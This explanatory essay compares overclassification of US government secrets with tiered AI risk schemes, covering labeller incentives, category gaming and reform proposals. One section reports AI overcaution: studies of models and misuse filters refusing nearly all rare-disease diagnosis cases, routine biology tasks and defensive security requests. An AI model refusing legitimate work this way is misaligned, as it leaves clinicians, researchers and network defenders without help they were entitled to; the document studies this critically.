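# What classification system failures teach about tiered AI risk policies

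## What is a tiered scheme, and what makes its tiers meaningful?

A tiered scheme sorts cases into a few ranked categories, called tiers, and applies stricter rules to the higher ones. Governments sort secret information this way, and lawmakers, public agencies, AI developers, employers and universities now do the same with AI systems and uses of AI. Tiers are useful because nobody can write separate rules for every document or program, and a single rule would be too strict for a spam filter or too lenient for software that scores people for loans. But this benefit depends on how well cases are sorted, and the people who sort them are often busy, cautious or have a stake in the result.

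Governments have far longer experience with secrets than with AI. The US classification system has "operated largely unchanged for over seventy years", according to the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees US government secrecy. The report also lists overclassification, or putting something in a higher tier than the criteria justify, among the system's long-standing problems. By contrast, the main obligations for "high-risk" systems in the European Union's AI Act have yet to take effect. Evidence of how AI tiers will work over time therefore has to come from elsewhere, and the secrecy record is a reasonable place to start.

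### The five parts, as they appear in US secrecy

Every tiered scheme has five parts. The criterion is the written test for putting a case in a tier. The labeller is the person or body that decides the tier, and the label is the mark that records the decision. The label triggers rules, which may require a locked safe or a safety test, or impose a ban. The way out is whatever moves a case to another tier once its label proves wrong or out of date.

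US presidents mostly set these parts of the system for classifying secrets by executive order, a directive to government agencies that needs no vote in Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* explains that such orders typically specify who may classify information, which levels and markings exist, who gets access and how information is declassified. Executive Order 13526 is Barack Obama's *Classified National Security Information* (2009).

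Its criterion is the harm to national security that a leak could reasonably be expected to cause. Information is Confidential if the expected harm is "damage", Secret if it is "serious damage" and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage". The information must also fall under one of eight subjects, such as military plans or intelligence sources, and the official classifying it must be able to identify or describe the damage. But only the adjectives distinguish one level from the next, and two careful officials could easily interpret them differently.

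Original classification is the first decision to classify a piece of information, and only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials with specific authority may make it. Derivative classification applies that decision to new documents. For example, an analyst who summarises a Secret report copies its marking onto the summary, and doesn't need original authority to do so. According to the Information Security Oversight Office, most people with a security clearance can classify derivatively.

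Nearly all the labels are copied. Lauren Harper writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* that the government reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones for 2017, more than 800 to one. The ratio is rough, because the agencies' figures were so inconsistent that ISOO has published no government-wide count since. Even so, a mistake in one original decision can spread to many documents whose authors never judged the matter themselves. Copying can also lengthen secrecy, because Obama's order requires an author who draws on several classified sources to give the new document the longest expiry period among them.

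To keep the copying uniform, agencies write classification guides, which list specific items of information and the level each must carry. A guide for a new radar might classify its maximum range as Secret and leave the name of its manufacturer unclassified. The analyst can then look up the level instead of weighing "serious" against "exceptionally grave" damage. Guides often fall short, however. Of the nine that the Information Security Oversight Office examined in fiscal year 2024, two failed to give the level for each item, and three lacked specific reasons or left too much of the decision to the reader.

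Besides the level, a document's label must show the official responsible, the reason for classification, an expiry date, and which portions are classified. Further rules cover storage and access. Under Obama's order, classification expires after ten years by default if the official can't set an earlier date. The order allows up to 25 years and forbids indefinite classification. People who hold the information may challenge its label, with protection from retribution and a right of appeal. An official in significant doubt between two levels must choose the lower one.

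The order's text discourages excessive secrecy at several points, yet ISOO complained about overclassification more than fifteen years after Obama signed it. A sensible criterion and a written process for declassification have evidently not been enough to prevent overclassification.

### Four kinds of AI scheme

The best-known AI scheme is a law. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, describes four levels of risk in the AI Act:

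| Tier | Examples | What the label triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring; "nudification" apps | A ban |
| High risk | CV-sorting software; credit scoring; AI in robot-assisted surgery | Risk assessment, good-quality data, logging, documentation, human oversight |
| Transparency risk | Chatbots; deepfakes | Disclosure that a machine is involved |
| Minimal or no risk | Spam filters; AI in video games | No new rules |

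The vast majority of systems are in the bottom tier. General-purpose models, which underlie many products, fall under separate rules, with extra requirements for those that may pose "systemic risks".

The EU AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, according to *Risk levels* by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. But a company normally classifies its product by checking whether the product or its use is on a list, not by calculating either quantity. Recruitment is a listed use, for example, so CV-sorting software is ordinarily high-risk, and its maker is the first to decide whether the description fits. Some listed systems can qualify for an exemption, although their makers must still register them in an EU database, as the law firm Steptoe points out. The duties for listed uses such as recruitment start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built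 into products such as lifts and toys start on 2 August 2028.

The Act now has something like a classification guide. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give practical examples of systems that should and should not count as high-risk. Unlike a secrecy guide, which sets the level an item must carry, the guidelines offer the Commission's interpretation. Their examples are not exhaustive, so a company with an unusual product still has to reason by analogy.

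Rules for government agencies are a second kind of scheme. In the United States, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, by budget director Russell Vought (2025), sets requirements for federal agencies' own AI. Its one special category, high-impact AI, replaced the previous administration's several levels, as ML Strategies (2025) reported. An AI use is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with legal or similarly significant effects, as quoted on the legal site Mondaq. An agency that relied on a program's output to decide who gets housing assistance would be a clear case. If a caseworker reads the same output along with a thick file, the answer depends on how much influence counts as "principal," and the agency is best placed to know how much the output had.

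Each agency labels its own AI uses. *Memo 25-21* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, an online collection of AI policies, requires each agency's chief AI officer to set up a process for identifying high-impact uses, track them centrally and arrange an independent review before anyone accepts the risk. For uses labelled high-impact, the agency must test the AI before deployment and assess its likely impact. If the agency can't reduce the risks properly, it must stop using the AI.

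AI developers have built a third kind around capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a company has said it will apply stronger safeguards. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a category for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company usually tests a model on relevant tasks and uses the results to determine which safeguards it needs. These tests show only the minimum a model can do, so it may be more dangerous than its tier suggests. The companies also decide where the thresholds lie. Caputo and colleagues call this an important political question, which governments have so far left to the developers.

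The most modest schemes are the lists that employers and universities write for their own staff and students. A hypothetical university might let students use AI to check grammar, require them to disclose its use in drafting, and forbid it in examinations. The US memorandum (AGORA text) similarly requires agencies, as public employers, to set clear expectations for staff about appropriate AI use, particularly where AI supports consequential decisions. Under such lists, the labeller is often the student or employee, who decides in the middle of a task and may leave no record. That makes the label the weakest of the five parts, since others may have nothing to check.

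### Four ways for a label to go wrong

Suppose a county government sorts its AI uses into two tiers, ordinary and restricted. A use is restricted if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision about a person, and restricted uses need a bias test and a yearly review. The personnel office buys a program that reads job applications.

At first the program only copies dates and qualifications into a table, and recruiters still read every application. A nervous official labels it restricted anyway, so the county spends part of its testing budget on a clerical tool. This is overclassification, which in AI policy generally means treating a low-risk use as high-risk.

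The next spring the office turns on a scoring feature, and recruiters begin to read only the twenty applications with the highest scores. The program now belongs in the restricted tier. If the official, who has not heard how recruiters use the scores, moves it to the ordinary tier, that is underclassification, which means placing something in a lower tier than the criteria justify.

If the head of personnel instead knew exactly what the scores do, but described the program on the form as a "reading aid" to get it running before the summer hiring round, the label would be just as wrong, but better training would not have helped. This is category gaming, which means choosing or describing a case so that it gets a label useful to the labeller, regardless of the criteria. It can make a label too high as well as too low.

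A year later the housing office asks for the ordinary label for its own scoring program, citing the personnel office's program as a precedent. The parks department then does the same. After five years the ordinary tier, which once held spell-checkers, holds a dozen programs that in practice make decisions about people. This gradual change in what a tier contains, while its written definition stays the same, is called drift. It can happen without any one official making a large mistake, so it is hard to spot without comparing a tier's contents from year to year.

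### Four tests of a meaningful tier

A tier can fail without anyone breaking a rule, so counting violations is a poor way to judge whether it works, and there are four better tests.

If two people who know the same facts put the same case in different tiers, the label mainly reflects who assigned it. For example, the State Department may approve a document for release, only for the CIA to insist that it stay secret. Harper, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls this pattern "not unusual" and attributes it to a lack of objective standards.

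One test of a tier is whether it separates cases that differ in risk. People can agree on every label and still fail this test, as officials would if they stamped every page Secret. A list of uses, like the AI Act's, probably makes agreement easier, but it can put a trivial recruitment tool in the same tier as one that decides careers. This test is the hardest to run because it requires a measure of harm that is independent of the label. Caputo and colleagues favour numerical estimates of likelihood and severity where modelling is possible, and worked-out scenarios for harms where the margin of error would be too wide.

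One test of a tier is whether its label changes what people do. At one agency that the Information Security Oversight Office inspected, the classification guide met the requirements, but none of the employees interviewed used it or knew that it existed. It is too early to apply this test to the AI Act's high-risk tier, because the label triggers none of the tier's main duties until December 2027, though some companies may already be preparing.

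One test of a tiered scheme is whether its errors get corrected. A correction can change a single label, as when someone challenges a Secret marking, or the criterion itself. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, changed a criterion. The Act treats certain "safety components" of products as high-risk, and lawmakers concluded that its definition was unclear enough to extend the high-risk label further than the risks justified. The new text excludes AI meant only for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation. The correction came before the high-risk duties began, but it also makes the result depend on the system's intended purpose "as determined by the provider", which gives more weight to the account of the party that would bear the duties.

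### Where the comparison with secrecy is weak

Secrecy labels attach to documents, whose text doesn't change. The danger of releasing a document can change, but it often fades with age, so expiry dates suit these labels. An AI system may become riskier after it is labeled, through an update or a new use, as the county's program did when someone switched on the scores. An expiry date would be the wrong remedy for that. Caputo and colleagues recommend that developers assign tiers repeatedly, from before a model's main training until after its release. We can learn less from secrecy labels on this point, because their best-known problems involve labels that stay too high for too long.

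The other weakness concerns who pays for a label. An official who marks a page Secret usually bears little of the cost, which for the government as a whole was $8.8 billion in fiscal year 2009, excluding the intelligence agencies, according to ISOO figures cited by the Congressional Research Service. A company that labels its own product high-risk has to pay for the documentation and oversight itself, and may reach the market later. If labellers respond to their own costs, officials should tend to set secrecy labels too high and companies should tend to set AI risk labels too low. There will be exceptions, because a compliance officer whose employer pays for the tests, and who would be blamed for an accident, has incentives much closer to the official's than to those of the company's owners.

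## Why do labellers choose too high a tier?

Government studies suggest that US officials set secrecy labels too high. Franklin Roosevelt began the modern classification system with an executive order in 1940, and every government study of overclassification since then has found it widespread, according to *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability* (Goitein and Shapiro, 2011). The two lawyers wrote for the Brennan Center for Justice, an institute that argues for less secrecy, but the studies they cite come from committees that Congress or the government set up.

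### The same finding since 1956

The Coolidge Committee, which studied classification for the Secretary of Defense, warned in 1956 that overclassification had "reached serious proportions". A year later, a commission on government security reported receiving papers marked Confidential that could fit that category "only by the widest stretch of the imagination". In 1958, a House subcommittee asked about a wartime Navy report called "Shark Attacks on Human Beings", which was still classified. The report covered 69 attacks, most from before 1941, and included an article from a 1916 museum magazine.

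Later inquiries reached similar conclusions for different reasons. In 1985 the Stilwell Commission, which the Defense Secretary created after Navy members were arrested for espionage, was looking for weaknesses in security, but it still concluded that "too much information appears to be classified". The Moynihan Commission (1997), a bipartisan congressional body, found that officials too often used classification to keep the public from understanding how the government makes policy. The 9/11 Commission wrote that security rules "nurture overclassification", and that this had made it harder for agencies to share what they knew before the attacks.

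Governments almost never adopted these reports' recommendations, as Goitein and Shapiro note. The Information Security Oversight Office raised the problem again in August 2025 and reported that White House-led talks on reforming the rules had continued through 2024 without producing a new policy. The Public Interest Declassification Board (PIDB), which advises the President on secrecy, spent part of 2025 evaluating options for "structural reform".

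### Estimates from 50 to 90 percent

In 2016 Jason Chaffetz, who chaired the House oversight committee, told a hearing that by various estimates "50 to 90 percent of classified material is not properly labeled" (quoted in Hathaway, *Secrecy's End*, 2021). Older statements by insiders, cited in Goitein's *Modernizing the Government's Classification System* (2023), match both ends of that range. Carol Haave, a senior Defense Department official, put overclassification at 50 percent in 2004. Rodney McDaniel, who had been executive secretary of Ronald Reagan's National Security Council, thought only ten percent of classification was for the "legitimate protection of secrets".

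These are the opinions of experienced people, not measurements. To measure the rate, someone would have to draw a random sample of classified documents, have qualified reviewers relabel them without seeing the original marks, and count how often the original mark was higher.

The estimates measure different things. J. William Leonard, then the director of ISOO, said in 2004 that over half of the information "really should not be classified", although it might meet the criteria. He was objecting to the criteria, or to officials who use them to the full, rather than to labels that break them. A Defense Department task force under the physicist Frederick Seitz suggested in 1970 that the volume of classified material could fall by as much as 90 percent, but its estimate covered only scientific and technical information. Chaffetz's phrase "not properly labeled" could also cover a missing date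 or a label that was too low.

Inspections by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) come closer to measuring overclassification. ISOO reports that in fiscal year 2024 its inspectors reviewed 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34 percent of them. The most common was a missing list of sources, and others included wrong expiry dates and faulty "classified by" lines. The inspectors also check whether the level is too high or too low, but ISOO published no separate figure for that, and four of the five agencies mainly used information that other agencies had classified. The 34 percent is therefore evidence of paperwork errors, and the rate of overclassification remains unknown. It is probably high, because many people with access to classified information and no obvious reason to exaggerate have thought so.

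### What an official risks with each mistake

Goitein and Shapiro blame the incentives of the people who apply the labels. An official who fails to protect a sensitive paper may be reprimanded or fired, and disclosing secrets can be a crime. Someone who marks a harmless paper Secret almost never faces consequences. A former FBI official called it "a truism that no one ever got in trouble for over-classifying". In 1956, the Coolidge Committee had already described an "understandable tendency to 'play safe'" among subordinates whose seniors criticised them for releasing too much but rarely for protecting too much.

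Penalties for overclassification exist on paper, and they have grown. Richard Nixon's order allowed a reprimand for repeated abuse, Jimmy Carter's added suspension and dismissal, and Obama's covers carelessness as well as deliberate abuse. But Goitein and Shapiro found no sign that anyone had ever lost a job or the authority to classify for overclassifying. In 2023 Goitein told the Senate that nobody had ever faced serious consequences for it.

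Agencies could hardly punish over-classification when they didn't look for it. The executive order requires each agency to inspect its own classified work, but of 18 agencies that ISOO visited in fiscal year 2005, seven had no inspection programme and another seven had programmes that never reviewed a document. Readers of classified papers seldom challenge the classifications either. In fiscal year 2010 they brought 722 formal challenges, while agencies made nearly 77 million decisions to classify. Even if only one decision in ten was wrong, there was about one challenge for every 10,000 mistakes.

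Busy officials also save time by classifying. To leave a paper unmarked, they have to read it closely enough to be sure nothing in it is sensitive. Former staff of the Secretary of Defense's office, who often worked to tight deadlines, admitted to classifying virtually everything they wrote before a decision was final.

Marking a document as classified, by contrast, takes a few clicks, and on many classified computer systems a menu offers a default level. When Goitein and Shapiro wrote, the rules did not require officials to write down what damage a leak would do. Officials could give just a category reference as their reason, such as "1.4(b)" for foreign government information. Someone working from a classification guide could cite the whole guide, even if it ran to hundreds of pages.

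Lin (2014), in *A Proposal to Reduce Government Overclassification of Information Related to National Security*, thinks Goitein and Shapiro missed a factor. Neither the classifier nor the agency pays for a classification decision, so classification is what economists call a free good, and people overuse free goods.

Some officials have worse motives, such as hiding misconduct, but the explanation from incentives doesn't depend on them. Most of the evidence for it is only testimony, and comparing labels at agencies with harsher and milder penalties would test it better. Vague rules also contribute, and Goitein's testimony gives them as much weight as incentives. But vagueness alone should produce errors in both directions. The lopsided penalties explain why officials who are unsure usually choose the higher tier.

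### The labeller's rule

The tendency to choose the higher tier follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose an official thinks a document has probability p of being sensitive. Let Co be the loss from a needless label and Cu the loss from a missed one, and assume a correct decision causes no loss.

If the official labels the document, the label is needless only if the document is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × Co. If the official leaves it unmarked, the expected cost is p × Cu. Labelling is the cheaper choice when

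(1 − p) × Co < p × Cu,

which rearranges to

p > Co / (Co + Cu).

The right-hand side is the threshold. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, and the official should label whatever is more likely than not to be sensitive. The threshold falls toward zero as a missed label becomes worse compared with a needless one.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 documents each have a 20 percent chance of being sensitive, 300 have a 1 percent chance and 600 have a 0.05 percent chance. On average, the groups contain 20, 3 and 0.3 sensitive documents. A needless label does the public 1 unit of harm, and a missed one does 19. For the official, a needless label also does 1 unit of harm, mostly through extra effort, but a missed one does 999 because it could end a career.

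| | Official weighs public costs (1 and 19) | Official weighs private costs (1 and 999) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 5% | 0.1% |
| Documents labelled | 100 | 400 |
| Sensitive documents among them | 20 (20%) | 23 (5.75%) |
| Needless labels | 80 | 377 |
| Sensitive documents missed | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Total cost to the public | 142.7 | 382.7 |

The private costs lead the official to label 300 more documents, of which only three are sensitive. Labelling those three saves the public 57 units, but the 297 needless labels cost it 297 units. The official has judged every document correctly and broken no law. Better training in spotting sensitive information would not change the result, because the official already knows that each of these documents has only a 1 percent chance of being sensitive.

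In the example, an official who correctly weighs the harms to the public still applies 80 needless labels out of 100, well within the insiders' estimates of 50 to 90 percent. Those estimates therefore do little to prove that officials label too much, since officials can't catch real secrets without also labelling some documents needlessly. To prove it, a critic would need to check whether the documents that barely qualified for a label were worth protecting.

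The labels also become less informative. One labelled document in five is sensitive in the first column, and about one in seventeen in the second. People who handle them may stop taking the mark seriously. Hathaway recounts that Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, complained of an email that wished him a merry Christmas and was marked Top Secret. Goitein told the Senate that excessive labelling leads officials to lose respect for the system and cut corners in protecting real secrets. The numerical example leaves out this effect, so it probably understates the harm a needless label does to the public.

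Obama's order sets a higher threshold for classification by telling officials not to classify when they have significant doubt about the need. But it does not change what happens to an official who follows it and turns out to be wrong. Goitein and Shapiro expected officials to keep their old habits unless someone held them to the new default.

### Proposals to change the costs

If the account is right, a reform has to raise the official's penalty for a needless label or lower the penalty for a missed one. In the example, the official would leave the 300 doubtful documents unmarked if the penalty for a needless label were a little over 10 units instead of 1, or if the penalty for a missed one were less than 99 instead of 999.

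Goitein and Shapiro propose both kinds of change. Original classifiers would fill in a short electronic form explaining what damage a leak could do and why that damage justifies the chosen level. People classifying from a guide would cite the paragraph they relied on and explain why it applies, while those who copied a marking from a source document would only have to name the source. In an emergency, an official could delay the explanation for ten days, but the document would then lose its classification unless the official had completed the form.

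Each agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog with some independence from management, would then audit classifiers at random, reading perhaps 20 to 30 documents from each. Classifiers would be audited again six months later if their error rate was above 25 percent, if they ignored the procedures, or if they classified for a forbidden purpose. The 25 percent allowance is meant to leave room for honest disagreement. Officials who kept failing would face remedial training, then a bad report in their file, then suspension and finally permanent loss of their authority to classify. Their managers would lose bonus pay too.

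The authors also propose a "hold harmless" rule to protect people who leave doubtful items unmarked. An agency could not punish a derivative classifier for failing to mark something unless a properly marked source, a current guide supplied with training, or an explicit spoken warning had made its status clear. Original classifiers would have similar protection for reasonable decisions made in good faith. This is arguably the most important proposal, because audits alone could leave officials afraid of marking too much as well as too little. It would also cost little. Agencies might worry that it would excuse carelessness, but the authors would keep the penalties for negligence.

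To encourage challenges to classification decisions, Goitein and Shapiro proposed that agencies accept them anonymously and pay about $50 for each success, or $100 if it came on appeal. They suggested trying the whole set of reforms at one or two agencies for two or three years. When Goitein testified in 2023, no president had taken significant action on classification since 2009.

Steven Aftergood, a secrecy researcher at the Federation of American Scientists, doubted that written reasons would achieve much. His response, FAS's *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability* (2011), shares the report's title. He thought that few classifiers knowingly abuse their authority, and that an official who has to justify a questionable decision will find a way to. He preferred to have people with independent views review classification decisions and look for a consensus.

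His objection is strong against forms used on their own. Once an official has a stock paragraph to paste in, a needless label again takes almost no extra effort. Goitein and Shapiro foresaw stock answers and relied on the audits to catch them, but they conceded that auditors might lack the expertise to see through a plausible justification and might side with the classifier. Aftergood's alternative avoids this problem by involving people who would not take the blame for a leak. No panel could review tens of millions of decisions a year, but it could review the guides that many of those decisions follow.

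### Charging for classification

Lin would make agencies pay. Each classified document would have a cost equal to the number of words at each level multiplied by a price for that level:

C = Σ Ci × Wi,

where Ci is the price per word at level i and Wi is the number of words in paragraphs marked at that level. Unclassified words are free. In his example a document has 4,000 unclassified words, 450 Secret words at a price of 5 and 200 Top Secret words at a price of 50. Its cost is 2,250 + 10,000, or 12,250. The Top Secret paragraphs account for most of this although they are much shorter.

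Every office would receive a yearly budget that it could spend only on producing classified documents. If it spent less, it could keep some or all of the savings for other work. If it overspent, it would have to move money from elsewhere, ask for more or earn credit by declassifying old documents.

The effect on the labeller's rule is easy to work out. A charge t applies to every label, needless or not, so labelling now costs (1 − p) × Co + t. The threshold becomes

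p > (Co + t) / (Co + Cu).

With the private costs of 1 and 999, a charge of 49 brings the threshold back up to 5 percent. A price is attractive because it leads the official to label the same 100 documents as someone who weighed the public's costs, without anyone changing the penalties for a leak or auditing decisions. It would also give an office a reason to put its secrets in a few short paragraphs and leave the rest of a document open.

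But the price has to be about right. In this example, a charge of 200 or more would push the threshold past 20 percent, and the official would stop labelling even the riskiest group. Within a level, a charge per word also stays the same however dangerous the words are, so an office short of money might leave a long, sensitive report unmarked and still classify a short, trivial memo. And the government would struggle to base the price on the cost of secrecy. Agencies' reported spending on security clearance investigations fell from $1.5 billion in fiscal year 2021 to about $300 million in 2023, then rose to $983 million in 2024. The Information Security Oversight Office could not tell whether the earlier falls were real or came from changes in accounting.

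### Do AI misuse filters err in the same direction?

AI developers face a similar choice when they guard their models against misuse. Many use filters to block requests or answers that look dangerous. A filter is a scheme with two tiers, allowed and blocked, and the developer decides how suspicious a request must look to be blocked. The developer would share the blame if a model helped someone make a biological weapon, whereas the user bears most of the harm when a filter blocks a harmless request.

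Companies that classify their own products have the opposite incentive, so this account implies that AI companies will choose too low a tier in one setting and too high a tier in another.

| Labeller | Who mainly pays for a needless high label | What the labeller risks by missing one | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official classifying a document | Other agencies and the public | Discipline or dismissal | Too high |
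| Developer setting a misuse filter | Users with legitimate work | Blame for a disaster | Too high |
| Company classifying its own product | The company | A penalty, if a regulator notices | Too low |

Evidence on filters partly fits the prediction. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave standard medical test questions to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5. Fable 5 refused 17.4 percent of the questions in MedQA, a set modelled on the US medical licensing exam. On RareBench, which asks for likely diagnoses from a list of symptoms, it refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. The other three models refused none of the RareBench cases and at most 0.4 percent of the MedQA questions.

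Difficulty does not explain the MedQA refusals. Fable 5 refused or wrongly answered 258 questions, and the other three models all answered 215 of those correctly. Rewording also helped little. When the researchers removed a line that described the model as a clinical decision support system, Fable 5 still refused 90.7 percent of the RareBench cases it had refused before.

Anthropic had said that its biology filter targeted dangerous knowledge, such as how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's shell, and that its safeguards affected under 5 percent of sessions. That share can be low even when one kind of legitimate user finds almost everything blocked. Okonkwo and colleagues could not establish whether the filter caused the refusals. Anthropic has since released a successor to the model, so the figures may no longer apply.

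*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of error. It gave 16 combinations of models and agent software 61 routine tasks adapted from published biology and 46 invented tasks that concealed a hazard. One routine task was a request for molecules that would bind to a cobra toxin, as in work on antivenom. One hazardous task was a request for help producing an unnamed protein, which could be identified as a toxin only from the attached file. The systems refused between 7 and 74 percent of the routine tasks and between 1 and 62 percent of the hazardous ones, and nearly all refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

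Most of the refusals came from the developers' filters, before the model had worked on the problem. With GPT-5.5, for example, a filter blocked 40 percent of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4 percent. Systems that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. The researchers concluded that the filters were mostly reacting to words such as "pathogen".

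Incentives alone cannot explain this problem. A cautious labeller with good information blocks a lot of harmless work but catches nearly all the dangerous work. These filters also blocked a lot of harmless work, but they missed more of the dangerous work. They estimated the rule's p poorly, so moving the threshold mostly traded one error for the other. Even a developer with the right incentives could do badly with such a filter.

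Wintermute and colleagues made their test hard by choosing routine tasks full of alarming words and deliberately hiding the hazards, so their percentages are a poor guide to everyday use. Many of the researchers work at biotechnology companies that would benefit from looser filters. They also point out that their routine tasks are not perfectly safe, and that developers have not agreed on how much research to give up for safety.

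High refusal rates may be justified for some subjects. If helping with one dangerous request did a million times as much harm as blocking a harmless one, the public's own threshold for blocking would be about a one-in-a-million chance of misuse. Blocking a lot of ordinary virology might then be sensible. Blocking a request that lists the symptoms of a child with a metabolic disorder is much harder to defend, because the chance of misuse is tiny and the answer may matter to the patient. The RareBench result is therefore the better evidence of overclassification.

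Developers also differ from secrecy officials because their customers can leave. A biologist whose work one model keeps refusing can try another, which gives developers a reason to correct needless blocks. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of how models handle risky biology, describes some developers as refusing broad categories of biological content and others as more permissive. It proposes refusing a narrower set of dangerous information.

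Computer security has had the same problem. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend computer networks against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2 percent of the requests overall, and 43.8 percent of those for help making systems harder to attack. Attackers can choose tools without such limits, so the refusals hindered the defenders instead. The models are now old, so these refusal rates are historical figures.

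One finding still bears on how to design a filter. The models refused 21.8 percent of requests in which the students said they had permission, compared with 11.6 percent of the others. Removing the statement from the same requests cut the refusal rate to 13.7 percent. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to treat such claims as a trick, since attackers make them too. Anyone can type that they are authorised, so the claim is weak evidence. A developer that checks who its users are has better evidence, and Wintermute and colleagues argue that a service for verified scientists should not have to meet the same standard as a chatbot open to everyone. Such checks would let a developer block fewer legitimate requests without accepting more risk, although they would cost money.

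## How are categories gamed, upward and downward?

Labellers game a category when they start from the label that suits them and describe the case to fit it. An official who marks a harmless paper Secret out of caution is not gaming the category, because they have still tried to judge whether the paper is sensitive. Under secrecy rules, the label that suits labellers is usually a high one, because it denies other people access, while under most AI rules it is a low one, because a high tier brings them work and expense.

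### High labels as a tool

In 1947 an official at the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US nuclear programme, wrote a memo about the government's radiation experiments on human beings. Goitein and Shapiro recount that the official told staff to classify as Secret any document that mentioned such experiments and "might have [an] adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Gaming is rarely this clear, because officials rarely write down a motive that has nothing to do with foreign enemies.

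Some cases were pettier. In the 1950s Congress paid for heavy military cargo planes. The government converted them into plush passenger planes, then classified photographs showing the conversion. When a member of the House Appropriations Committee wrote to ask about it, someone stamped his letter Secret too.

Other officials have used high labels to get noticed. A retired intelligence official told a journalist that colleagues classified papers so they wouldn't get lost on a reader's desk. A general told a secrecy expert that he read only Top Secret papers because nothing lower was worth his time. If enough readers do the same, an author who correctly chooses a lower label risks being ignored, so honest authors have a reason to raise their labels too.

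Officials can also use a high label to shut out a rival. Former intelligence officers told the *Washington Post* that the CIA had moved some of its most sensitive information to a higher level so that staff of the National Counterterrorism Center, which belongs to a different agency, could not see it. This is an accusation, and the CIA could have replied that limiting access reduces leaks. But another former CIA official described the same tactic, classifying an operation and putting it in a channel that a critic can't open, as "tried-and-true" for dealing with critics inside the government.

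When the FBI wiretapped Martin Luther King Jr., an official marked a document Top Secret to make a leak to King less likely. The official also worried that the attorney general might reprimand King over the material, which would probably end the flow of information. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, wrote on the memo that the attorney general did not need a copy.

Officials can also game categories by using a low label. In the late 1980s Ronald Reagan wanted Congress to support military aid to El Salvador, whose government some members suspected of links to death squads. When asked for records, the U.S. government released the parts of a CIA report in which Salvadoran officers promised to punish human rights offenders. It kept secret the report's conclusion that El Salvador's leaders could not carry out "a real crackdown" on the death squads. The selection was misleading, but an audit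 of single labels would easily miss this because each passage's label might seem acceptable on its own.

Nobody knows how much classification is gaming. Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's case against publishing the Pentagon Papers, later wrote that classifiers were mainly worried about embarrassment. A former national security official under Reagan thought that protecting bureaucratic turf might account for as much as 90 percent of classification. These motives can overlap, but the two men disagreed about which was the main one, and neither had a sample of classification decisions to check. Secrecy researcher Steven Aftergood thought deliberate abuse was rare. Goitein and Shapiro's cases show that officials have gamed labels for decades, sometimes at the top of an agency, but striking cases can't show how often this happens.

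### A ban that depends on motive

Obama's order forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. Goitein and Shapiro point out that the ban has no mechanism for monitoring compliance, and that a violation depends on the classifier's intent. As long as the classifier can name some effect on national security, however remote, it is very hard to prove that the real purpose was to hide a mistake.

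Often there is both a legitimate and an illegitimate reason to classify a document. A paper about radiation experiments might reveal something about weapons research and also lead to lawsuits. An official who cares only about the lawsuits can cite the weapons research, and an auditor who reads the form will see a legitimate reason. A document like the 1947 memo would show the real motive, but anyone who knows about the ban has good reason not to write one.

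Investigators can sometimes infer a motive from what people do later. After George W. Bush's secret programme of warrantless wiretapping was exposed, his administration pressed to continue it and persuaded Congress to change the law to allow parts of it. This weakened the obvious defence of the secrecy, which was that disclosure would make the programme useless. Goitein and Shapiro infer that officials had classified it at least partly because its legal basis was shaky. Their inference is reasonable, although a programme can lose some of its value through exposure and still be worth keeping. But this method is poorly suited to routine enforcement, since it needed a leak and a long public fight, and it reveals little about any individual official's intent.

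An easier approach is to ignore the motive and ask whether release would plausibly cause the damage that the label requires. Papers on the converted cargo planes would fail that test whatever the classifier's motive. Information that is both dangerous and embarrassing would stay secret, which is a real drawback if the secrecy conceals misconduct. But an auditor could apply the test with only the document and some knowledge of the subject.

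### Why AI rules usually reverse the direction

When a company labels its own product high-risk, or a US federal agency labels one of its AI uses high-impact, it takes on the resulting duties itself, unlike an official who marks a document Secret.

Simple arithmetic shows how strong the temptation to choose a low label can be. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50 percent chance (q) that a regulator who looked at its system would call it high-risk. Meeting the duties would cost an illustrative 200,000 euros (D), and the fine (F) could be up to 15 million euros. Let c be the chance that a regulator looks at all.

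With the high label the company pays D. With the low label it pays c × q × F on average. Underclassifying is cheaper when

c × q × F < D,

or

c < D / (q × F) = 200,000 / (0.5 × 15,000,000) ≈ 2.7%.

If the company expects regulators to check fewer than about one system in 37, it saves money by choosing the low label. Secrecy officials face the same kind of threshold, but their incentives are reversed, so they classify too much information.

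Rearranging the formula also shows how likely a system must be to count as high-risk before the honest label becomes cheaper.

| Chance of a check | The high label is cheaper if the chance of a high-risk finding is above |
|---|---|
| 1% | Never |
| 2% | 67% |
| 5% | 27% |
| 10% | 13% |

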